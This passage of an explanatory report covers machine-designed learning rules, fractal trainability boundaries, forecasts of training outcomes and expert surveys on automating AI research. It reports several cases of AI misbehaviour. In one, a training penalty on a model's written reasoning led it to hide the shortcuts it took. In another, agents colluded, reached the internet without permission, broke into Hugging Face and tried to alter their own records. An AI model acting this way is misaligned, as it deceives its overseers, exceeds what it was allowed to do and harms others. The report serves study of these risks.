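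*Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. A point jumps between −1 and 1. Its path is chaotic, so a tiny error in its starting position soon ruins any forecast of where it will be. But when the point is in the left half, it crosses to the right on the next jump about 20 per cent of the time, and it crosses back about 30 per cent of the time. In the long run it spends 60 per cent of its time on the left and 40 per cent on the right, so its average position is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1. Adjusting the two percentages to raise this average works well if one tries a few nearby settings and compares the averages, but badly if one follows the slope along a single path. Evolution strategies, the method behind VeLO, take the first approach. Researchers who prefer meta-gradients usually keep the inner training runs short, but Goldie and colleagues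 warn that this biases the search.

Training under a fixed rule can also be erratic. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 units by ordinary gradient descent, using separate step sizes for its first and second layers. Each picture of the results has almost 17 million pixels, and each pixel's colour shows whether training with one pair of step sizes succeeded by converging or failed by diverging. The boundary between success and failure was fractal, which means that it never becomes a simple line however far one zooms in. Each magnification revealed new islands of failure among the successes and of success among the failures. This continued over more than ten powers of ten in all six versions of the experiment.

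Suppose someone knows the two step sizes only to within a small error ε. The outcome is then uncertain for pairs near the boundary, and the share of uncertain pairs is proportional to ε^φ. Because there are two step sizes, φ is 2 minus the dimension of the boundary. A smooth line has dimension 1, so φ is 1, and making the error ten times smaller cuts the uncertain share to a tenth. One of Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries had dimension 1.55, so φ is 0.45, and the same gain in precision cuts the uncertain share only to about a third.

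*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) repeated the experiment with a small language model of about 96,000 weights, trained on Shakespeare with the common optimiser Adam. In one region the boundary had a dimension of about 1.98, so a tenfold increase in precision would remove only about 5 per cent of the uncertainty.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because a developer knows the exact step size and can run the training to see what happens. Near the boundary, she can't infer the result from earlier runs with similar settings. Further away, similar settings do give similar results, and Sohl-Dickstein notes that some parts of the boundary are not fractal at all. If only the last layer learns, for example, the training reduces to linear regression, which people can solve with a formula.

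The boundary still matters because good settings tend to lie close to it. Larger steps speed up training until they make it fail, so a search that rewards fast learning moves towards the boundary, as do human engineers. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) found that sensitivity to the starting weights became widespread at about the step size at which the network learned fastest.

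Mathematicians have since explained part of the pattern. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding ripples to a very simple loss is enough to produce a fractal boundary, once the ripples are strong enough to create extra dips. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar (2025) calculated the largest step size that works for a small problem. Suppose training has to find two numbers u and v whose product is 1, with a loss of ½(uv − 1)², starting from u = v = 2. Their formula gives a critical step size of 2/3. At exactly this value, both numbers alternate between 2 and −2 forever.

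Near the critical value, a tiny change in the starting point can decide whether training ends at u = v = 1 or, say, at u = 1.5 and v = 0.67. Both pairs multiply to 1, so the model gives the same answer either way. Chaotic training may therefore produce very different weights that behave identically. But when Liang and Montúfar added a penalty on large weights, a common practice, the boundary between successful and failed training also became fractal.

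Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that, for some training, no level of precision about the starting point would be enough to be sure which solution it will reach. Arbitrarily close to any starting point that leads to one solution, there are others that lead elsewhere. In Sohl-Dickstein's pictures, by contrast, the boundary is intricate but takes up no area, so enough precision would settle almost every case. Ly and Gong showed, partly by proof and partly by numerical measurement, that the conditions for this unpredictability hold in a tiny network, and they looked for signs of it in about 500,000 larger ones. In their main example, changing the starting weights by the smallest amount the computer can represent led to a different solution in 48 per cent of cases.

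The practical effect was much smaller than this figure suggests. Networks from almost identical starting points disagreed on only about 2.9 per cent of inputs, so their error rates could differ by at most about 2.9 percentage points. An observer could not have predicted which images a network would misread, but could easily have used an earlier run to forecast how often it would make errors. Ly and Gong could also make the training reproducible by using smaller steps, although this usually made the networks perform somewhat worse. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) likewise found that training was highly sensitive to small changes in the starting weights.

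People designed the learning rules in all of these experiments except the one by Metz and colleagues. Training is therefore sensitive under the methods companies use every day as well as under machine-made rules. Whether it is more sensitive under machine-made rules is unknown, because nobody seems to have made pictures like Sohl-Dickstein's for a rule such as Lion or Disco103.

### A discovered rule among other learners

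A learning rule may also fail because people use it in a new setting. A search using single agents in video games found Disco103, the DiscoRL team's broader rule. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) gave it to agents that work with a partner who is learning at the same time. This changes the problem because the partner's later behaviour depends on what the agent does now. They ran over 1,800 training and evaluation runs, mostly comparing Disco103 with MAPPO, a human-designed algorithm for teams.

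A team's reward may rise after training because the agent has become more skilled or because its partner has learned to make up for the agent's mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, Luo and Li tested every combination of trained and untrained agents and partners. In a short navigation experiment, the Disco103 team's reward rose by 1.07 points, but the trained agent with the untrained partner earned 0.12 points less than the untrained pair had. Looking only at the team's reward would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the agent. Luo and Li also paired each trained agent with ten unfamiliar partners.

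The table gives the main results for two tasks. In navigation, both agents must reach their own targets, and in the kitchen game Overcooked they must cook and deliver soup together. The navigation figures come from runs of about a million steps.

| Test | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, reward with own partner | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| Navigation, tasks completed with own partner | 68% | 95% |
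| Navigation, tasks completed with unfamiliar partners | 46% | 95% |
| Kitchen, score with own partner | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| Kitchen, score with unfamiliar partners | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Kitchen, score with unfamiliar partners before any training | 13.3 | 12.8 |

Luo and Li emphasise that Disco103 overtook MAPPO on reward in navigation and did over three times as well with unfamiliar partners in the kitchen. Both statements are correct, but the other results make them less impressive. In navigation, Disco103's agents collected slightly more reward than MAPPO's by getting close to their targets, but completed the task much less often. In the kitchen, both agents did worse with unfamiliar partners after training than before. Two of the ten partners follow a fixed script that makes soup very competently, and an untrained agent paired with one of them scores about 64 because it does not interfere much.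 Part of Disco103's advantage seems to be that its agents had learned less. MAPPO's agents had learned a routine with their own partner and bumped into unfamiliar ones in 28 per cent of time steps, compared with 13 per cent for Disco103's.

In a third task, two agents fly in formation and one shelters the other from the wind. When both agents learned from their shared flights, Disco103's average score stayed between 0.30 and 0.32 as the sheltering effect ranged from zero to one and a half times its normal strength. When the partner learned from separate flights instead, the score fell to between −0.17 and −0.49, with stronger sheltering giving worse results. MAPPO, a human-designed algorithm, scored between 0.45 and 0.56 throughout, so it performed better and depended less on how its partner learned.

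The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machine-made rule, because people designed MAPPO for teams. In a smaller set of tests, Luo and Li also included IPPO, in which each agent learns independently with a standard human-designed algorithm. Disco103 did better than IPPO on one of three tasks and worse on the other two. It lost to MAPPO in all 24 pairs of runs.

They attribute Disco103's difficulties partly to the games used in the search that produced it, which did not adapt to the player. The rule therefore has no way to account for how its actions will change what a partner learns. This can't be the whole explanation, since MAPPO has no way to do so either. Adapting Disco103 to partners through further automated training did not clearly help. In the kitchen game, the best adapted version gained 0.21 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.38 for the original rule, and neither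 gain was clearly different from zero.

An engineer could have foreseen that a rule from single-player games might do badly in teams, whether a machine or a human had designed it. The engineer would have found it much harder to guess which tasks would cause trouble, or that the way the partner learned would greatly affect one algorithm but have little effect on the other.

### Forecasts made before training

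Some results of training are predictable years of computing time in advance. The best-known examples are scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learns from. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.08 and the third is 0.16, so the expected loss is about 1.94. Doubling the amount of text should reduce it by about 0.03. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from 2023, describes an accurate forecast of that model's final loss from smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

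People usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss, which measures how well it predicts text, but forecasts of what it can do are less dependable. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI predicted the accuracy of two larger models on four multiple-choice benchmarks to within 2 percentage points, using small models that took about 1 per cent as much compute to train. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 review of existing data by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, found predictable improvement in only 39 per cent of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

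Researchers can also forecast some failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also from 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues took a sample of questions and measured how likely each was to draw a harmful answer from a model. They used the questions most likely to do so to estimate the highest likelihood they would find in a set of questions up to a thousand times larger. This method works for the kinds of failure that someone has thought to test for.

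A scaling law describes one way of training. If a machine invents a new update rule, the old formula may no longer fit, but engineers can train a few small models under the new rule and fit another. They would have reason to be careful, since small tasks were a poor guide to larger ones in the search for Lion. If the rule keeps changing during training, engineers can no longer learn much about the large model from the small ones.

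Luo and Li used measurements from early in training to predict how well agents trained with a machine-made rule would cooperate with unfamiliar partners after about a million steps. Adding a measure of how strongly the agent reacted when its partner learned from a small disturbance did not improve the predictions. It reduced the squared error by 0.0002 in one task and increased it by 0.0016 in the other. These figures average over Disco103 and MAPPO, so we can't tell from them which method's results were easier to forecast.

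### Surprises from human-designed training

Ordinary training has produced surprises at least as striking as any in the searches for new rules. For *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. On a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for a security class.

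The learning algorithm was standard, and the loss made the model imitate the examples, as intended. People had failed to anticipate how the model would generalise from those examples. Knowing the exact update rule did not help, because the unexpected behaviour came from the data combined with everything the model had learned before.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a different kind of accident. A training run penalised the model for taking shortcuts, but by mistake the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes down before it answers. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, which might have looked like progress. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

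A person caused this by applying an objective in the wrong place, and the learning algorithm then reduced what the penalty could detect. Google could have foreseen this kind of failure, though not its size, because Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in 2025 that models trained under such a penalty learn to hide their intentions. The accident also shows a risk in predicting a model's actions by monitoring its reasoning, since the people who read that reasoning would have become more confident in it just as it became less informative.

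### What a machine-made rule adds

A machine-made update rule that stays fixed probably adds a modest amount of unpredictability. Some of this comes from inexperience and should shrink with use. Engineers have used Adam for about a decade on a wide range of problems and know its usual failures, whereas few people have tried Disco103 outside the games and tasks described here. Some also comes from rules that are neural networks, because their behavior in a new setting is harder to predict than that of Lion's three lines.

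Using a search to find the learning rule also means that a flawed score can cause harm in a second way. The objective shapes what a model learns even when humans design the rule, but the score used in the search also shapes how the model learns. The effect may become visible only later, in models trained for other purposes. This is how the delivery robot got its forgetful learning rule.

Researchers could measure the difference in predictability by taking a human-designed rule and a machine-made one that perform equally well, training a hundred models under each, and comparing how much the results vary, how accurately small runs forecast large ones, and how often the models fail in ways that nobody had listed beforehand. No published study appears to have done all of this. Srikanth and colleagues come closest, but their machine rewrote an agent's code and left the language model's update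 rule unchanged. There is not even a comparison like theirs for a system that keeps revising its own update rule while people are using it.

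## Do experts think AI will ever do this without human direction?

Nobody has yet built a system that designs its own learning algorithm, keeps revising it and decides what to use it for, all without people. Most experts who have given an opinion think machines could take over AI research, including the design of learning algorithms. They disagree much more about when this could happen, and few surveys have covered whether people would still set the goals.

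### Two predictions from before 2021

The European Commission's *Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which examined copyright and patent protection for work produced with the help of AI, concluded that fully autonomous invention by AI did not exist and "will not exist for the foreseeable future". Kim and colleagues, who also doubt that machines are autonomous, quote this conclusion.

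How well the prediction in the Commission's study has held up depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Automated searches have since produced Lion and Disco103. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also mention an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. People wrote that pipeline and chose the games for DiscoRL's search. If any human involvement rules out autonomy, the prediction could never fail, because someone has to start every program. If invention only means finding a useful design that no person had thought of, the evolved NASA antenna arguably qualified before the study came out.

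A second prediction was too cautious. In *Will humans even write code in 2040*, Billings, McCaskey and colleagues (2017) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory expected machines to write most of their own code by that year. They reasoned that code generators already existed and that a growing variety of chips would make programming by hand difficult. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. At the leading developers, the prediction came true about 14 years early. Billings and colleagues were far too optimistic about self-driving cars, which they assumed would be common within a couple of years. They also imagined machines writing code under human direction, so the success of their forecast is not evidence about who will set the goals.

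### What the surveys asked

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One milestone related to learning algorithms was for an AI system to download a large language model and fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) without human help. The combined forecast gave this at least a 50 per cent chance by 2028. But an agent can fine-tune a model with a learning algorithm that people wrote, as the agents in PostTrainBench did in 2026.

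Another survey question was about research in general. It presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Most who answered thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

The dates in this survey deserve little trust because they depended heavily on the wording of the question. In the combined forecast, the chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task reached 50 per cent in 2047, but the chance that every occupation would be fully automatable did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how respondents imagined the two situations.

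The results may also depend on who answered. About 20,000 researchers were invited, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he objected because many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions about human extinction or something similar got similar answers, with a median of 5 per cent for three and 10 per cent for the other. That is a reasonable defence of the extinction figures, but it doesn't resolve the problems with the predicted dates.

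In a later survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51 per cent of researchers agreed and 24 per cent disagreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, a system at least as good as people at most tasks. The question gave no date, so researchers could agree even if they expected such a system to take centuries.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about automated AI research in a pilot study. Eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. At three times the speed, the progress made from 2018 to 2024 would take two years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters put the chance at 18 per cent in scenarios where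 AI outperformed people on month-long research projects. Eighteen people are too few to represent a field. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before, so a threefold increase now seems more likely than most of these forecasters thought.

Experts have also underestimated progress on the skills that AI research requires. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best model would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent. The test had only 15 problems, so this meant five correct answers, but a score forecast for 2030 should still not have been reached so soon. The Institute had earlier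 found that experts underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

In its spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Institute asked when a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. None of these questions was about inventing a learning algorithm. A model that can finish a day's programming might be very useful to someone with an idea for a new update rule, yet be unable to come up with a good one itself.

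### Twenty-five interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, which develop the most capable models, and nine were academics. The interviewers asked them whether they expected an intelligence explosion, defined as AI designing ever better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs human intervention.

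Only two of the 25 experts clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth. Seventeen described a gradual path from coding assistants to systems that handle parts of a research project, and then to systems that run whole projects. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One professor, however, expected AI to search through every setting that affects training, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work this way. A PhD student doubted that language models could produce field-changing ideas, but still expected AI to find significantly better ways to pre-train them within one or two years. This is one of the few forecasts specifically about learning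 methods. Epoch AI's test, in which agents failed to match a recent human method for later training, suggests that progress on learning methods has been slower than in coding. But it tested a different stage of training, and the student's two years are not over.

Several participants tried to explain the divide. One said that people inside the companies had seen old objections fail one after another. That experience is relevant, but firsthand impressions of AI can be wrong. In an early 2025 study, METR found that people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. Other participants pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Academics have incentives too. One participant said that a professor who raises the subject may look like a crackpot, and another said that the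 professor might lose funding.

The study can't establish how common these opinions are, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those with an interest in the subject were probably more likely to accept. Seven of the participants came from a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Field did the main analysis alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts for some of the counts. One count also differs between the abstract and the detailed results. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected the most capable research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who answered clearly did.

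### Full automation within a few years

Some of the people building the technology now expect full automation soon. Field writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that the leading companies often publicly claim to be on track for recursive self-improvement, and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind has said it already contributes to the laboratory's gains. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

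Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, think that AI will automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They reason that researchers work almost entirely on computers, that many of their results are easy to measure, and that AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. They also extrapolate from recent trends that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, though they call this tentative.

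Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expect it even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, they predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have AI with no human researchers than the world's best human team with no AI. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, they gave a chance of under 4 per cent to the amount of AI-driven acceleration they now infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

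Forecasters should change their minds in response to surprising evidence, but a forecast that moves this far because of one report depends heavily on that report. Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues use give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because some of the methods start from the same METR estimate and others extrapolate Anthropic's own figures. METR's range was also wide, and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence behind it.

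The AI Futures Project's forecasting record is good but not perfect. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 people who forecast AI progress for 2025. Two of them did worst on a benchmark of AI research tasks, where they expected faster progress than occurred. The group's most famous forecast, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described a scenario in which AI took over AI research during 2027. The authors later added a note saying that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be years apart when a forecast includes a long tail of later dates. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2029.

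Companies have a reason to sound confident, since the prospect of a machine that builds its own successors can help attract investors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared. But commercial interest cannot explain everything, because senior academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues. And the 1,171 employees asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing down the research their employers are paying for.

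### What might hold it up

Those who expect slower progress usually mention a shortage of computing power first. Eleven of the 25 interviewees did so, and five mentioned a shortage of data. Whether these shortages matter depends partly on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, which economists measure with a number called r. Doubling the cumulative research effort on AI software makes the software 2^r times as efficient. If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency would also double the supply of research labour.

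If r is 1.5, doubling the total effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient. Doubling the effort again requires twice as much additional work, but the machines do it 2.8 times as fast, so it takes about 71 per cent as long as the previous doubling. If r is 0.5, the machines become only 1.4 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 41 per cent longer. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

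Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. These estimates come from limited historical data, from a period when people did the research, and they don't account for the possibility that experiments would limit the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues report that such an acceleration appears impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. The search for Lion suggests they might, because many rules that did well on small models did worse on larger ones. But scaling laws show that small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones well.

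Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, and speeding up the researchers' work does not by itself shorten them. A company could work around this by repeatedly improving an already trained model, but nobody knows how much the model could improve this way.

Judgement may be the hardest part to automate. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to recognise the good ones. The *International AI Safety Report* says that researchers also have to work with ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether an algorithm helped. The difficulty of automating judgement is the strongest reason to doubt the early dates, since it matches what happened when METR asked models to design evaluations. It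 does not mean automation is impossible. One researcher at a frontier company said that until recently models could not even rank their own answers, and expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could do this well enough.

### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Eryk Salvaggio questions the term "recursive self-improvement". He argues that recent gains come largely from training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Success on these problems does not show that models are acquiring the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He also asks what the "self" is. Any such loop needs a signal to replace human judgement, and something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops being useful. A model cannot yet do this equally well for every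 part of its own development.

Salvaggio also expects a closed loop to degrade. He compares it to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which turns any sound into a howl. Improvement requires variety, but copies of one model have had the same training, so they tend to try the same things. As evidence, he describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents could set up the experiments, but they did not use feedback well and did not start again when an approach had clearly failed.

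The comparison with a microphone goes too far, because an agent that trains a model and tests it on fresh data gets information from outside itself. YouTube's agents even learn from how viewers react. The loop resembles microphone feedback only if the agent also judges its own results. The experiment is better evidence, and it fits Epoch AI's observation that agents kept repeating nearly identical training runs. But it shows only what current models do, and a better model or a mixture of different ones might succeed.

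A company whose models write the code, run the experiments and train the next model could make very rapid progress even if no machine, strictly speaking, improved "itself". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Whether a machine also decides what counts as an improvement is a separate question, and Salvaggio is right that the phrase "self-improvement" makes it easy to assume that it does.

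### Possible, but a bad idea

Others think full autonomy is possible and want to prevent it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told the Associated Press that full autonomy was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He thinks progress will speed up as AI does more of the research, because AI works much faster than people. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they do not think the companies will be able to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals in time.

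Chan and colleagues worry that people who no longer do the research will lose both the opportunity and the skill to notice mistakes. They cite a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents were each supposed to work on a hacking test in isolation. Instead, the agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments both require companies to report how far they have automated research and prepare ways to limit its pace, but they do not call for an immediate ban.

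Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the survey that Tech Brew described, four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent said it should. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, and neither was about whether automation was feasible. Researchers could support a pause because they expect full automation next year, or because they are worried about jobs.

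A ban would also need a definition. Field and colleagues discussed with some participants a principle from a 2024 meeting of scientists in Beijing, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Participants were divided on such "red lines". One forecaster objected that the more precisely a rule defines the forbidden step, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. For example, a rule against any change to a system's own code would forbid an agent from fixing a typo in it, while a rule based on a benchmark score might miss a dangerous system that scores badly. Many participants preferred rules that require companies to disclose what they are doing.

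The Trump administration has a different objection. It argues that the United States cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This argument is about competition and would apply whether automated research were one year away or twenty. One professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies were chiefly interested in making money from applications. A single interview from 2025 is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two countries' researchers may not be pursuing the same goal.

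### Who would set the goals?

The table shows what each of the main sources is about. In this table, "permission" means whether people should allow full automation.

| Source | Subject | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI abilities in general, including fine-tuning a model | Timing |
| METR's 2025 pilot | AI research | How fast progress would be after automation |
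| Forecasting Research Institute | Programming | Timing |
| Field and colleagues | AI research | Possibility, timing and permission |
| Chan and colleagues | AI research | Timing, speed and permission |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research | Timing and permission |
| Salvaggio | Improvement without human judgement | Possibility |
| Aguirre, in Fortune | Fully autonomous improvement | Permission |

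Machines have already designed learning algorithms, so there is little disagreement about whether they can. Forecasts that AI research will be fully automated don't usually imply that people will stop choosing the goals. The superhuman researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 would replace a company's research staff, but the company's managers could still decide what the machine works on and what counts as success.

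People might lose that choice without deciding to give it up. Chan and colleagues describe how a system with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of its successors, and managers who no longer understood the research might not notice. Axios reports that Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has imagined "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control. Anthropic also says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. None of these warnings comes with a probability. The closest figure is from the AI Impacts survey, in which the median answer was 10 per cent when experts were asked how likely it was that people would be unable to control future advanced AI systems and that this would cause extinction or something similar. The question did not cover less severe losses of control. Forecasts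 of when machines will be able to do the work don't show whether experts expect people to keep directing it, because an expert who answers "2028" may believe that people will direct the work for decades, or that they will lose control of it the following year.
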